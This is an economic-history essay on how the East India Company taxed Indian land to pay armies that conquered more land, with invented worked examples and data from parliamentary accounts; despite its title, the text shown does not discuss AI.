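# Land Revenue, Armies and Conquest: The East India Company's Feedback Loop and the Argument about AI Resource-Seeking

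## The Company, its territories and its accounts

The English East India Company was a trading firm, chartered by the Crown in 1600, that came to govern most of India. Between 1757 and 1857 it taxed Indian land to pay soldiers, used them to win more land, and then taxed that land too. Economic historians can follow this cycle, the revenue-army loop, in some detail because from the 1780s the Company had to report its Indian receipts and spending to the British Parliament every year.

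### A trading firm with an army

Shareholders owned the Company and received a dividend. A Court of Directors ran it from East India House in Leadenhall Street, London, and sent orders by sea to three governments in India, called presidencies: Calcutta (Bengal), Madras and Bombay. Each presidency had its own governor, council, army and accounts, and from the 1770s the head of the Calcutta government had the title of governor-general. The Company had a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, though its captains and clerks could also trade for themselves.

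The Company used force long before it turned to conquest. In History Today's *India versus the East India Company*, the historian Jon Wilson describes it as an armed bureaucracy from the start and cites the war of 1686–90 as evidence. Angry at Mughal taxes on its trade, the Company sent nineteen ships and six companies of soldiers against an empire that then ruled most of the subcontinent. It lost badly, but the Mughals let it stay because they thought its fleet might be useful. Wilson attributes the turn to conquest after 1740 mostly to events in India. The Persian ruler Nader Shah sacked Delhi in 1739, rival claimants fought over the Mughal provinces, and the Company enlarged its forts and garrisons in the disorder. Most of its recruits were sepoys, Indian soldiers who served under British officers.

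In 1757 Robert Clive, a clerk turned soldier, defeated the nawab (provincial ruler) of Bengal at Plassey, and the Company began to make and unmake nawabs. Seven years later it beat a coalition of northern rulers at Buxar. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company now collected taxes but was not quite a government. As Roy (2023) points out in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, officers of the old regime still ran much of the civil administration, and the Company paid the nawab an allowance to keep his court.

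The Company's trade shrank as its territory grew. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all of its trading in 1833. The Company then governed India in trust for the Crown and paid its shareholders out of Indian taxes. The Crown took over in 1858, after the rebellion that began among the Company's sepoys.

### The order of the gains

Two sources date the Company's acquisitions. One is a table, *Districts of British India, with Dates and Mode of Acquisition*, which the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compiled as an appendix to *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (2005). The other is a set of notes that the government's India Board wrote for Parliament, in *Affairs of the East India Company*, from the Journal of the House of Lords for 1830. The main gains were these:

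- 1757–1761: the country around Calcutta, with Burdwan, Midnapore and Chittagong.
- 1765: the diwani, and the Northern Circars on the coast above Madras, both by grant of the Mughal emperor.
- 1775: Benares, from the nawab of Awadh ("Oude" or "Oudh" in the Company's papers).
- 1792 and 1799: Malabar, Coimbatore, Kanara and other parts of Mysore, after two wars with its ruler, Tipu Sultan.
- 1799–1801: Tanjore, the Nizam of Hyderabad's share of Mysore, the Carnatic (the country inland and south of Madras) and the outer districts of Awadh, all by treaty.
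- 1803: Delhi, Agra and nearby districts from the Maratha chief Scindia, and Cuttack in Orissa from the raja of Berar.
- 1818: the lands of the Peshwa, the leading Maratha ruler, around Poona, and a tract of central India.
- 1824–1826: Assam, Arakan and Tenasserim, from Burma.
- 1843: Sindh.
- 1846 and 1849: the Punjab, in two stages, after two wars with the Sikh state.
- 1848 and 1854: Satara and Nagpur, on the ground that their rulers had left no valid heir.
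- 1856: the rest of Awadh.

The sources sometimes disagree. Banerjee and Iyer's table dates the whole Mysore gain to 1792, while the India Board, citing the treaties, dates most of it to 1799.

Nogues-Marco (2021), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, uses the historian John Richards's figures for the Company's territory and population. In 1765 the Company controlled about 378,000 square kilometres and 30 million people. By 1859 the territory under direct British rule had grown more than sixfold, to 2.5 million square kilometres, and its population nearly fivefold, to 145 million. Another 48 million people lived in the princely states, whose Indian rulers kept their thrones under British protection. The 1765 population is uncertain, though. Roy puts Bengal alone at 41 million in 1761, which would mean the population under direct rule grew about three and a half times.

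### Land revenue and who collected it

Land revenue was a yearly tax on farmland, and every government in India depended on it. In the late sixteenth century the Mughal emperor Akbar claimed about a third of the grain harvest in his northern provinces, and a century later Aurangzeb ordered that the tax take half the produce. The Company demanded similar or larger shares. Its first land tax in Madras, in 1765, was half the gross produce, and in 1817 the Madras Revenue Board estimated the government's share at 60 or 70 percent in some districts. These shares are hard to compare across regimes because villagers hid cultivated land from Mughal assessors, who usually collected less than they demanded, and nobody measured harvests accurately until the Company's large surveys.

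The tax's share of the Company's revenue is much clearer. Nogues-Marco finds that land supplied 78 percent of gross revenue in 1787–88 and still 48 percent in 1857–58. Over the same period, the share from the Company's opium monopoly rose from 4 percent to about a fifth. The salt monopoly and customs duties made up most of the rest.

In Bengal the collectors were zamindars, rural magnates who took rent from the peasants, passed on the state's share and had some power to police their districts. The Company suspected them of hiding what their estates could pay, so in the 1770s it auctioned the right to collect, often to moneyed outsiders. The zamindars kept their hold over the tenants and fought with the outsiders, and the Company got neither a steady income nor the sums it expected. In 1793 it gave up and introduced the Permanent Settlement. Each zamindar received a deed to an estate, which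 he could sell, mortgage or leave to his heirs, and in return owed the government a sum fixed for ever. Roy notes that the sum was more than most of them could pay at the time.

The effect is visible in the Journal of the House of Lords, which puts the land revenue of Bengal, excluding Benares, at between £3.30 million and £3.31 million in each of the six years from 1809–10 to 1814–15. With land revenue flat in its oldest province, the Company could increase its income only through other taxes or by taxing land elsewhere.

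In most of Madras and Bombay, Company officials surveyed the fields and dealt directly with each cultivator, or raiyat, under the raiyatwari system. They usually set the tax as the money value of a share of the estimated average crop, and revised it from time to time. In the Punjab and the North-Western Provinces, the region around Agra and Allahabad, a village body was jointly responsible for the whole village's tax. Banerjee and Iyer class the Central Provinces as a landlord area, a mistake that *On the colonial origins of agricultural development in India* (Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, 2012) corrects.

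These choices involved a good deal of guesswork. Banerjee and Iyer describe how Thomas Munro, the chief advocate of the raiyatwari system in Madras, argued that it would raise output, protect peasants, secure the revenue and restore ancient custom. The Madras Board of Revenue made the same four claims for a landlord system.

### Gross revenue, net revenue and the rupee

Gross revenue is everything the government collected, and net revenue is what remained after the costs of collection and the allowances that the Company owed to Indian rulers, their families, and district and village officers. In 1787–88 gross revenue was £7,075,774, and collection and allowances took £1,519,010, leaving net revenue of £5,556,764. By 1857–58 gross revenue was £31,706,776 and net revenue was £25,480,941. The deduction averaged 21 percent of gross revenue over the seventy years and stayed close to that share.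 Part of it was a continuing cost of expansion, because many of the allowances went to princes who had signed away their revenues.

The Company still had to pay for the army, the courts, the civil service and the interest on its debt out of net revenue in this sense, so it was not profit. The "Net Revenue" column in the official papers can mislead because it also deducts the cost of the army and the civil government. For 1809–10 it shows only £2.7 million out of a gross £16.5 million.

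The presidencies kept their books in Indian money until the mid-1850s, and the India Board converted the totals into sterling at official rates. In the accounts of 1830, the "current rupee", Bengal's unit of account, was converted at two shillings, or ten to the pound, and the Bombay rupee at two shillings and threepence, or just under nine to the pound. The pagoda, a southern coin worth three and a half Madras rupees, was converted at eight shillings. Treaties count in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million). At the 1830 rate, a lakh of current rupees was £10,000 and a crore was £1 million. Because officials set the rates, small movements in the sterling figures are not very reliable.

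### How Parliament got its accounts

Before Plassey the Company's bookkeeping had a good reputation. Mann (2002), in *From Ledger to Budget*, traces how war and taxation ruined it. Calcutta's ledger for 1757 gives the cost of Clive's campaign as exactly one million pounds. Clerks scattered military spending across the pages and put a great deal under "sundry accounts", where Mann suspects Company servants were hiding private business. At one point Calcutta left more than £200,000 of interest payments out of its books, and when London noticed, it professed astonishment that so many accountants had missed them.

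Parliament began asking for the Company's books in 1767, arguing that taxation was its responsibility. In 1771 about £1 million in bills of exchange reached London. Calcutta had issued these orders to pay without the directors' knowledge, and the Company could not meet them. The Company received financial relief, accompanied by new legislation. The acts of 1773 capped the dividend and, according to the National Archives' *Accounts compiled for Parliament, the Treasury and the Board of Control*, required the Company to send accounts to the Treasury every half-year. Compliance was poor, and in 1785 the directors complained that Calcutta had made no entries in its general or revenue books since 1781–82.

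The 1784 India Act created a Board of Control (the India Board) of six privy councillors, who could see all the Company's papers and give its directors orders. The Company now had to submit a yearly statement of its trading profits, territorial revenues and debts. From 1785 Henry Dundas, the minister who dominated the Board, presented an "India Budget" to the House of Commons. Governor-General Cornwallis, who arrived in 1786, put Calcutta's accounts under a single department. The continuous figures that historians use start at about this time, and Nogues-Marco's series begins in 1787–88. The yearly budget ran to forty pages in 1788 and ninety in 1857.

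Figures from before the mid-1780s are therefore much less reliable than later ones, and they cover the years when the loop began. The later figures also need care. Mann finds that London and Calcutta still formed quite different pictures of the finances for years after the reforms, depending on which papers had arrived.

### What the accounts leave out

Corruption is the most obvious gap in the accounts. The books record what Parliament allowed, so they omit presents, bribes and officers' private fortunes, which Nogues-Marco does not try to estimate. They also omit what a zamindar took from his tenants beyond the sum he owed the government, so they measure the state's income and not the burden on the peasant. The Company's officials did occasionally enter plunder by mistake, as when they credited part of the Deccan prize money, the loot of the last Maratha war, as ordinary revenue. The correction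 appears years later as a military charge of £600,905.

The Company's trade is also hard to separate from its government. An act of 1813 told the Company to keep separate accounts for its commercial and territorial branches, and the directors and the India Board then bargained over which items belonged to which branch. According to another account in the Journal of the House of Lords, the commercial branch paid the territorial branch's bills in England, including officers' pay, military stores and a cast-iron bridge for the nawab of Awadh. The territorial treasuries repaid it by advancing money in India to buy goods. By April 1821 the territorial branch owed the commercial branch £2.3 million on this account. The Company's debts are also hard to divide, since they might have come from a war or from a cargo of cotton cloth, and after 1833 all of them fell on the Indian taxpayer.

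From 1809–10, the papers of 1830 separate the revenue of the Company's "original possessions", roughly what it held in 1790, from that of the "ceded and conquered countries" it had since gained by treaty or war. For 1826–27 they give the ceded and conquered countries a gross revenue of £11.5 million, almost as much as the original possessions, and £8.3 million after charges. In its notes, the India Board called these figures only an "Approximation to Accuracy". Bombay's clerks in particular did not always keep old and new lands apart, and from 1815–16 Calcutta counted Cuttack, which it had conquered in 1803, among the original possessions. The most important omission for judging conquest is that, according to the notes, the charges for the new lands exclude both general civil government and military occupation, so the £8.3 million is what the conquests yielded before those expenses.

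## What it means for conquest to pay for itself

Conquest pays for itself only if a province yields more than the government spends on its garrisons and courts and, usually, on a war debt. The receipts of the ceded and conquered countries alone are therefore not enough to determine whether conquest paid.

### The loop and its condition

The revenue-army loop has three links: revenue pays for soldiers, soldiers take territory, and territory yields more revenue. Any of them can fail. A government may lose its taxes to its own collectors, pay an army that is then defeated, or win a province too poor or too rebellious to support the troops in it. Even if every link holds, the loop sustains itself only if conquest brings in more money than it cost.

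For a single war, the condition is:

R − G > i × C

R is the new province's yearly net revenue. G is the yearly cost of holding it, mostly for the garrison but also for the courts and civil offices. C is the cost of the war, and i is the interest rate on the loan that paid for it, so i × C is the yearly interest.

The condition includes interest on the loan but not repayment of the principal, because a state can leave a debt outstanding as long as its lenders agree to renew it. If a state pays for the war out of savings, i is the rate of return the money would have earned elsewhere. Dividing R − G by i gives the most a state can spend on a war without losing money on it.

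### Two invented provinces

Suppose a state borrows 1,000,000 at 10 percent, fights a war and wins a province that yields 300,000 a year net. (All the figures are invented.) The interest is 100,000 a year. If the garrison costs 120,000, the state gains 80,000 a year. If the people resist, or a hostile neighbour lies across the new border, and the garrison costs 250,000, the state loses 50,000 a year. The table also shows what happens if the state repeats either war until it holds four such provinces.

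| Yearly sums | One cheap to hold | Four cheap to hold | One costly to hold | Four costly to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | 300,000 | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Garrisons | 120,000 | 480,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Interest | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Gain or loss | +80,000 | +320,000 | −50,000 | −200,000 |

Gains from cheap provinces compound if the state uses them to fund further wars. At 10 percent, the 80,000 from the first province pays the interest on a new loan of 800,000. If costs and revenues stay in the same proportion, that loan wins a province worth 144,000 a year after its garrison. The interest on both loans is already covered, so the whole 144,000 can pay the interest on a third loan, of 1,440,000, which wins land worth about 259,000 a year. Each round yields 1.8 times as much free revenue as the last. That multiplier is R − G divided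 by i × C, here 180,000 over 100,000. The loop sustains itself as long as the multiplier is above one, similar provinces are left to take, and lenders are willing to finance the wars.

For the costly province the multiplier is one half. The state with four costly provinces has the same territory, revenue and debt as the luckier state, and it spends about twice as much on soldiers. But all those soldiers are holding down the provinces, and the state has to find 200,000 a year from somewhere else to keep them there. It is weaker than when it started, even though its territory has grown fourfold. If it borrows to cover the loss, the debt compounds. With a single costly province, the original debt of 1,000,000 grows to about 1.8 million after ten years and the interest rises to almost 180,000 a year, while the province still yields only 50,000 after paying for its garrison.

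The ruler of such a state has an obvious motive to look for another province. One that was cheap to hold would cover the loss on a costly one and leave 30,000 over. Another costly one, won by another expensive war, would double the loss. But the same costly province, taken by treaty or threat instead of war, would bring in 50,000 a year, exactly enough to cover the loss. The state therefore has most reason to want land it can take without fighting, even land that would never have repaid a war. This is the logic of debt-driven annexation, the taking of territory to pay for the debts and armies left by earlier wars.

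Interest matters as much as soldiers. At 5 percent, the interest on the war loan falls to 50,000 and the costly province breaks even. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy 2010) puts the cost of credit in England at about 5 percent, half the Indian rate. A state owes the interest whether it wins or loses, so even the cheap province is a good bet only if the chance of victory is better than five in nine.

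Land that yields more revenue also tends to cost less to garrison. Roy estimates that land on the Ganges floodplain may have been up to four times as productive as land in the dry interior. Fertile districts gave more revenue per square mile, which lowered the burden of administering them and policing potential rebels. The state that started with the richest land therefore had an advantage in both revenue and costs.

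Roy's test for sustainable growth is looser than the condition above. A state passes if it spends a relatively high share of its budget on the army while its revenue expands. Roy finds that only the Company succeeded in eighteenth-century India. The Maratha Peshwa's revenue, for example, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813. The test does separate states that grew from states that shrank, but the invented state with four costly provinces would also pass, since its revenue quadruples and most of it goes to the army. Roy examines debt separately, but judging whether conquest paid for itself requires considering debt alongside revenue and army spending.

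### Plunder, trade, tribute and heavier taxes

War can enrich a state, or its friends, in ways that do not form a loop.

Plunder is the simplest case. If an army seizes a treasury worth 1,000,000, the state can repay its war loan at once and may come out well ahead. But the army cannot seize the same treasury again the next year, so plunder provides no recurring income to support a larger army. It can start the loop, or rescue a state whose loop is failing, by reducing C.

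Trade profit can pay for soldiers year after year, and the Company's did so before it had much land. But trade profit depends on customers and prices, so it does not grow by a fixed amount with each district taken. War can also raise merchants' profits without bringing the treasury anything. The economic historian Frederic Lane called such gains protection rent, which Tilly (1985) illustrates in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. If a merchant pays his prince 10 pounds for safe access to a market and his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, the merchant gains 5 pounds from his prince's greater efficiency.

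Tribute is harder to tell from the loop, because it can recur. *Tributes, Tariffs, Taxes and Trade* (2009) defines tributes as variable levies that rulers exact at irregular intervals, and treats them as public revenue distinct from taxes. The ruler who pays tribute keeps his own tax collectors and often his own army, so he can stop paying when the threat recedes. Much of the warfare in eighteenth-century India was for tribute. According to Roy, the Marathas and Mysore expanded less by outright conquest than by sending military missions to richer neighbours to demand protection money. Roy calls this "militarism", a military outpost on top of a land-revenue system that others run, and contrasts it with "statism", the attempt to control the army and the land revenue together. The Company did both. It controlled the revenue in Bengal, as the full loop requires, but at first it only placed troops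 in Awadh.

Finally, a state can pay for a bigger army by taxing its own land more heavily. Its revenue and army then grow together, much as they do in the loop, but the state needs no new territory, and the growth is limited by what its own subjects can pay or will put up with. The Company had given up this option in Bengal with the Permanent Settlement.

### The European idea behind it

Most of the theory about armies and taxes concerns that last kind of growth. The political scientist Samuel Finer described an "extraction-coercion" cycle in 1975, and Centeno (1997), in *Blood and Debt*, treats it as the key to how war built states in Western Europe. By the sixteenth century, professional armies beat all others and needed a steady supply of money. Governments reached further into their societies to get it and kept much of the new machinery after wars ended, which let them support larger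 armies. Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*, describe the same cycle, in which a stronger central state coerced more revenue from the public and became stronger again.

The sociologist Charles Tilly summarized the idea as "war made the state, and the state made war". In his 1985 essay, he says states use force to fight rivals abroad, suppress rivals at home, protect their clients, and extract the means to do these things. Success at any one generally helps with the others. He describes conquest as a short-run way to raise capital, like selling assets or dispossessing the rich. In the long run, he argues, rulers needed regular taxes and regular access to lenders.

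In Lane's example, a prince who spends 50 million pounds holding off his enemies and keeping order, and collects 75 million in taxes from his subjects, gains 25 million. Lane calls this gain "tribute", in a different sense from the one above. It equals R − G for land the prince already holds, with no war debt to subtract.

Lane also saw that the result depends on who owns the government. A self-interested monarch would keep costs at whatever level gave him the largest gain. Managers who owned the government would tend to keep costs high by raising their own wages. The Company's owners were shareholders in London and its managers were officials and officers in India, so G could include a good deal of spending that no garrison needed, and a conquest could lose money for the Company while benefiting the men who carried it out.

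Another of Tilly's points applies to the costly province. Taxes and debts that rise in wartime rarely fall back to their old level, which economists call the ratchet or displacement effect. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. A state that has raised an army for one war will probably still be paying for much of it when the next opportunity comes, so the soldiers then seem cheap to use. Tilly says the essay offers few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as an outline of possible connections.

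The term "fiscal-military state", meaning a state organised around raising taxes and loans to keep a permanent army, comes from the historian John Brewer's study of England between 1688 and 1783, *The Sinews of Power* (1989). Brewer was attacking an old view, which the book's review in The New York Review of Books traces to the great Whig historians, that England had a small, weak and decentralised state compared with France. England's capacity to borrow suggests otherwise. Kreps and Rao, citing Brewer, report that by the end of the American War of Independence 66 percent of British tax revenue went to servicing debt. For India, Roy prefers "military-fiscalism", a similar term that Martin Wolfe coined for Renaissance France.

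War does not automatically lead to stronger taxation. Centeno tested the European pattern, in which war built up the tax system, on eleven Latin American countries that fought dozens of wars in the nineteenth century and spent most of their budgets on armies and war debts. The wars mostly failed to build strong tax systems. Chile and Brazil, which have the best data, never raised half as much revenue per head as Britain, and at least two-thirds of it came from customs duties, against about a third in Britain. Centeno concludes that the cycle of war and taxation starts only if a state has no easier source of money, already has an administration that can handle the new revenue, and has enough control and enough local allies to make taxing its own people worthwhile. Spain's Habsburg kings, for example, had American silver and willing lenders, so they could fight for years without taking firmer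 control of their provinces' finances.

The same requirements apply to a conqueror. An army can win a province quickly, but R will be small unless someone there knows who owes what and can make them pay. The Company was lucky to take over land where Mughal officials and zamindars had been collecting revenue for generations.

The loop also depends on a richer treasury improving the chance of winning wars, which was not true everywhere or at all times. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, built a model of this and used data from 374 battles. If money is not crucial for victory, the threat of war discourages rulers from building up their ability to tax. Once money is crucial, cohesive states invest in that ability, divided states drop out of the competition, and the two groups diverge.

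Kreps and Rao argue that in early European war finance, conquest and tribute "could only go so far", and self-sustaining warfare needed domestic revenue. The Company's case does not really contradict them, because the Company turned conquered land into a source of something like domestic revenue, with its own collectors and courts. Unlike European rulers, it did not first have to raise a large tax at home.

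### Cumulative resources

Political scientists who study the causes of war ask how the prospect of such gains affects the chance of fighting. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, calls a resource cumulative if controlling it helps a state to protect or acquire other resources. He hypothesizes that war is more likely when resources are more cumulative, because each gain or loss then leads to further ones and states compete harder over them. In his course notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he gives three examples of cumulative resources: industry that a state can convert into military power, buffer territory, and the credibility of threats and promises.

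Land revenue fits the definition whenever R − G is greater than i × C. The other examples involve gains that this calculation can miss. Buffer territory may yield little tax and still pay for itself if it moves the frontier to a river or removes an enemy, so that the state needs fewer troops in the provinces behind it. This saving counts as a reduction in G, but it is easy to invent. A governor who wants a war can nearly always claim that the next district will make the last one safer, and nobody can check the claim until the army is there. The new district then has its own frontier, so the governor can make the same claim again.

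Van Evera thinks that resources are seldom highly cumulative, especially in modern times, but that governments often believe they are, and that these false beliefs explain more wars than actual cumulativity does. The invented provinces show how small the mistake can be. If a government spends the 1,000,000 expecting a garrison to cost 120,000, and then finds that it costs 250,000, one wrong forecast has left it with a growing debt instead of a self-feeding loop.

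The Company is an important case for this argument because its growth from a few coastal settlements is hard to explain without some cumulativity. But Van Evera's theory concerns the chance of war, and a state may fight for revenue that it never gets. Growth in territory is therefore weak evidence that a resource was cumulative, and stronger evidence has to come from the Company's accounts.

### Size, distance and overextension

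So far each new province has cost as much to win and hold as the last. This is unlikely to last, since a state usually takes the nearest and richest land first. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the cheap province's garrison costs 120,000 and that each later garrison costs 30,000 more than the one before, because the province is further from the capital. Each province still brings in 300,000 in revenue and costs 100,000 in interest. The first three provinces gain 80,000, 50,000 and 20,000, while the next three lose 10,000, 40,000 and 70,000. The state should stop at three, but its total gain is still 30,000 after six and becomes a loss only with the seventh. A ruler who looks only at the total would therefore take four provinces too many before seeing a loss.

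The sociologist Randall Collins built a theory of the rise and fall of empires around size and distance. According to the blogger Ian Welsh's summary, states with more territory and resources, including those of their allies, tend to expand. So do states at the edge of a region, because they have fewer neighbours to guard against, which Collins calls the marchland advantage. The Company had an unusual version of this advantage, since its bases were on the coast and no Indian power could match it at sea.

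Turchin (2018), in *Historical Dynamics*, turned Collins's theory into mathematics, with separate models of size and distance, of position, and of the way conflict affects a government's legitimacy. An equation of the size-and-distance kind is:

dA/dt = c × A × e^(−√A / h) − a

A is the state's territory, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows or shrinks. The term c × A means that more land gives more resources for war, and c measures how well the state turns those resources into conquests. The square root of A stands for the distance from the centre to the frontier, because the radius of a territory grows with the square root of its area. h measures how far the state can project its power. Each time the frontier moves out by h, the power that reaches it falls to about 37 percent of what it was. Finally, a is the steady pressure from neighbours, which takes territory away.

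With illustrative values of 0.1 for c, 10 for h and 2 for a, a state with 30 units of land shrinks until it disappears. A state with 40 units grows slowly at first, fastest at 400 units, and then more slowly until it settles at about 2,200. Beyond that size, the losses from distance exceed the gains from extra land. The equation therefore gives a threshold for growth and a ceiling on size. An increase in h, from better roads or steamships, raises the ceiling, and a weaker neighbour lowers the threshold.

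The equation leaves out debt, which greatly changes how growth ends. Without debt, a state's growth depends only on its present size, so it approaches its ceiling smoothly and stays there. Turchin therefore treats geopolitics as a "first-order process", one without the delays that produce booms and busts. Loans add a delay. A state can borrow to conquer provinces past the point where they pay for themselves, hold them for some years on further loans, and meet the cost later, when it owes more interest on the same land.

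## How land revenue became a standing army

In September 1765, a few weeks after the Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, Robert Clive wrote to the directors in London that he expected Bengal to yield 250 lakhs of sicca rupees, its silver coin, in the coming year. By his estimate, the emperor would take 26 lakhs as tribute, the nawab would take 42 lakhs for his court, and the Company's civil and military costs in peacetime could never exceed 60 lakhs. The remaining 122 lakhs, which Clive converted to £1,650,900, would be clear gain.

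### Clive's estimate and the accounts

The actual surplus was much smaller. *The Economic History of India Under Early British Rule* (Dutt, 1902) includes Clive's letter and accounts that a House of Commons committee published in 1773. The sums below are in millions of pounds.

| Year | Gross collection | After tribute, allowances and collection costs | Civil and military spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
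| 1765–66 | 2.26 | 1.68 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| 1766–67 | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1767–68 | 3.61 | 2.36 | 1.49 | 0.87 |
| 1768–69 | 3.79 | 2.40 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| 1769–70 | 3.34 | 2.09 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| 1770–71 | 3.33 | 2.01 | 1.73 | 0.28 |

Clive forecast the revenue quite well. At the exchange rate in the letter, 250 lakhs is about £3.4 million, and from the second year on the Company collected that much or very nearly. Even in 1770–71, after a famine that may have killed a third of Bengal's people, the collection hardly fell. But he underestimated the costs, which he put at sixty lakhs, or about £810,000. The Company spent one and a half times his estimate in the first year and more than twice his estimate by the fifth. His figure was for peacetime, and Madras was at war with Mysore from 1767 to 1769, but spending stayed high after that war ended. Over the six years the surplus averaged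 about £670,000, two-fifths of what he had estimated.

The directors also wanted the surplus revenue sent to London as Indian goods for sale. In May 1766 they noted that a diwan of the old kind collected the revenue, paid for the army and the nawab's court, and sent the remainder to Delhi. They told Calcutta that this was "not the office we wish to execute". Roy estimates that at the peak about a third of Bengal's revenue went on goods for London. Within a few years, however, the cost of government had risen so far that the Company was buying its cargoes with bills on London or with bonds at 8 percent. Costs rose partly because Bengal was paying much more for armies serving elsewhere and to support the other presidencies.

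### From the field to Calcutta

Land revenue came from peasants' crops. Henry Colebrooke, a Company revenue official, calculated in 1795 that cultivators paid more than half of their gross produce in some districts and more than a quarter in others. In Bengal the money passed through a zamindar, who kept a margin. The Company then deducted collection costs and allowances, and the government in Calcutta could spend the rest.

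Those deductions took about 21 percent of gross revenue. Nogues-Marco compares this with northern India in Akbar's later years, when collection cost about 37 percent: 10 percent for the zamindar, 7 for local officials and 20 for the revenue collector. She concludes that the Company collected more cheaply by replacing intermediaries with its own officials, and that the saving went to British officers instead of Indian elites. The comparison probably overstates the Company's saving. The Mughal figure includes the zamindar's share, but a Bengal zamindar's margin after 1793 never entered the Company's books, so part of the difference comes from how the two states kept accounts.

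During the main wars of conquest, the Company paid for its army mostly from the land tax, which still supplied 76 percent of its gross revenue in 1812–13 and 66 percent in 1827–28.

### The Permanent Settlement as a fiscal device

Soldiers expect to be paid in bad years as well as good ones, and Bengal's revenue in the 1770s was too unsteady to pay them reliably. The Company did not know how much tax people could afford, and Warren Hastings, the governor-general, wanted to find out before promising taxpayers anything. He assigned the work to two junior servants and a few Indian assistants, in a region of about forty million people, and the directors were unimpressed. Philip Francis, Hastings's chief opponent on the governing council, thought the task was hopeless because the value of land changed with the weather every year. He wanted to set a moderate, fixed tax and leave the zamindars to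 manage. When Cornwallis arrived in 1786, the government still lacked the information Hastings had wanted.

The Permanent Settlement of 1793 let the Company enforce its land tax with a new penalty, the sale of a defaulter's estate. Under the nawabs, a zamindar who fell behind might be visited by an officer with armed men, or by nobody, and he rarely lost his estate unless he was disloyal. Francis had argued in the 1770s that fear of a sale was "the only probable instrument of keeping them to their engagements". But that threat works only if the estate is worth something to its owner and a buyer can be sure of keeping it. The saleable deeds of 1793 and the Company's new courts met both conditions.

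In an invented example, a zamindar collects 11,000 rupees a year in rent and owes the government 10,000. The other 1,000 is his income, and if investors expect a return of 10 percent, his estate is worth about 10,000 rupees. If a bad harvest leaves him 3,000 rupees short, he stands to lose an asset worth more than three times his debt, so he will try hard to borrow the money. If he cannot, the government sells the estate and recovers its 3,000 from the price, and the new owner owes the same 10,000 every year. The government never needs to know what the fields produce, as long as somebody is willing to buy the estate.

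Cornwallis's government set the demand higher than past collections, expecting that only zamindars who could pay would stay. Many could not pay, and the sales of their land broke up the large estates and made bankers and officials landlords. According to Roy, the military and noble families among the zamindars had lost their place within a few years, so the policy that secured the revenue also removed men who might have raised troops against the Company. Most zamindars accepted the bargain without much resistance, partly because it gave them legal protection they had not had before.

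Judging by the accounts, the settlement made Bengal's revenue steadier more than it made it larger. Roy puts the revenue at £2.6–2.8 million between 1706 and 1768 and £5.8 million around 1796, but it had already passed £5 million by about 1790, before the settlement. Roy's early figure also looks low beside the £3.6 million gross that Dutt gives for 1767–68, and the later one includes salt and opium as well as land. Roy notes that Bengal ran a surplus from 1793 to 1837.

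Prices had risen too. Rice cost five times as much in 1776 as in 1728, while the revenue had only about doubled, and Hastings used this to argue that the burden had fallen. Francis replied that heavy taxes had pushed prices up. Nogues-Marco cites an estimate by the historian Peter Marshall that Bengal's land revenue in the early 1790s was 20 percent higher in real terms than in 1757, a much smaller increase than the doubling in pounds.

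### The army's share

Parliament decided who had first claim on the money. The charter acts of 1793 and 1813, which renewed the Company's right to govern, ranked the uses of the territorial revenue once the Company had covered the costs of collection:

1. the army and navy;
2. interest on the debt it owed in India;
3. the civil and commercial establishments;
4. goods to ship from India and China to Britain;
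5. repayment of the Indian debt.

If the revenue fell short, the law therefore required the Company to pay its soldiers and lenders before it paid for judges, clerks and cargoes. The order changed in 1833, when the Company gave up trade and Parliament put the shareholders' dividend ahead of the other charges.

The spending followed the law quite closely. These figures come from Nogues-Marco's reconstruction of the budgets, with the sums in millions of pounds:

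| Year | Gross revenue | Land's share of revenue | Military charges | Military share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1787–88 | 7.1 | 78% | 3.1 | 74% |
| 1797–98 | 8.2 | 75% | 4.6 | 77% |
| 1807–08 | 16.0 | 75% | 7.6 | 70% |
| 1817–18 | 18.3 | 71% | 9.3 | 77% |
| 1827–28 | 22.8 | 66% | 10.4 | 67% |
| 1837–38 | 19.5 | 59% | 6.7 | 47% |
| 1857–58 | 31.7 | 48% | 16.0 | 48% |

Nogues-Marco puts the average military share at nearly 70 percent in one passage and nearly three-quarters in another. The share averages about 64 percent across the fifteen years she tabulates, falling from about three-quarters in the 1780s and 1790s to about half from the 1830s on. By then the Company had cut its military spending, and its charges in England, including the dividend, had grown.

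Roy counts 153,000 men in the Company's standing army in 1808. Divided among them, that year's military charges come to about £50 a man, including officers, horses, guns and stores. Bengal's revenue in 1795 was about £52 a square mile before collection costs, so, very roughly, one square mile paid for one soldier.

### Regular pay

A sepoy did not necessarily earn more than the soldiers he fought. A foot soldier in a Maratha chief's household troops earned 8 rupees a month in 1800. Roy thinks a simple comparison of wages would mislead, because the armies were made up so differently, and finds the difference in whether the employer kept to the contract. Maratha infantry pay rarely followed the stated rules. Haidar Ali, the general who ruled Mysore from 1761, promised his cavalry fixed wages, but when money ran short he paid them for fewer days and expected them to make up the rest by plunder.

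The Company could make promises that lasted for decades. In the early nineteenth century, soldiers in Madras could retire on half pay after 22 years, and the Bengal army settled invalids and retired men on grants of land. Roy has found no record of a pension plan in the Indian armies. Indian rulers also gave land to soldiers, but they do not seem to have followed any stated policy. The Company's policy was meant to let it disband large numbers of trained men without trouble when the wars ended.

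The Company's money also let it choose its recruits. The Bengal army recruited mostly from the peasantry of the Ganges plain, particularly Brahmins and Rajputs from Awadh and Benares, and kept caste distinctions in the barracks so that service raised their social standing. Few of these men had held a position in another ruler's army, so they did not bring a rival commander with them.

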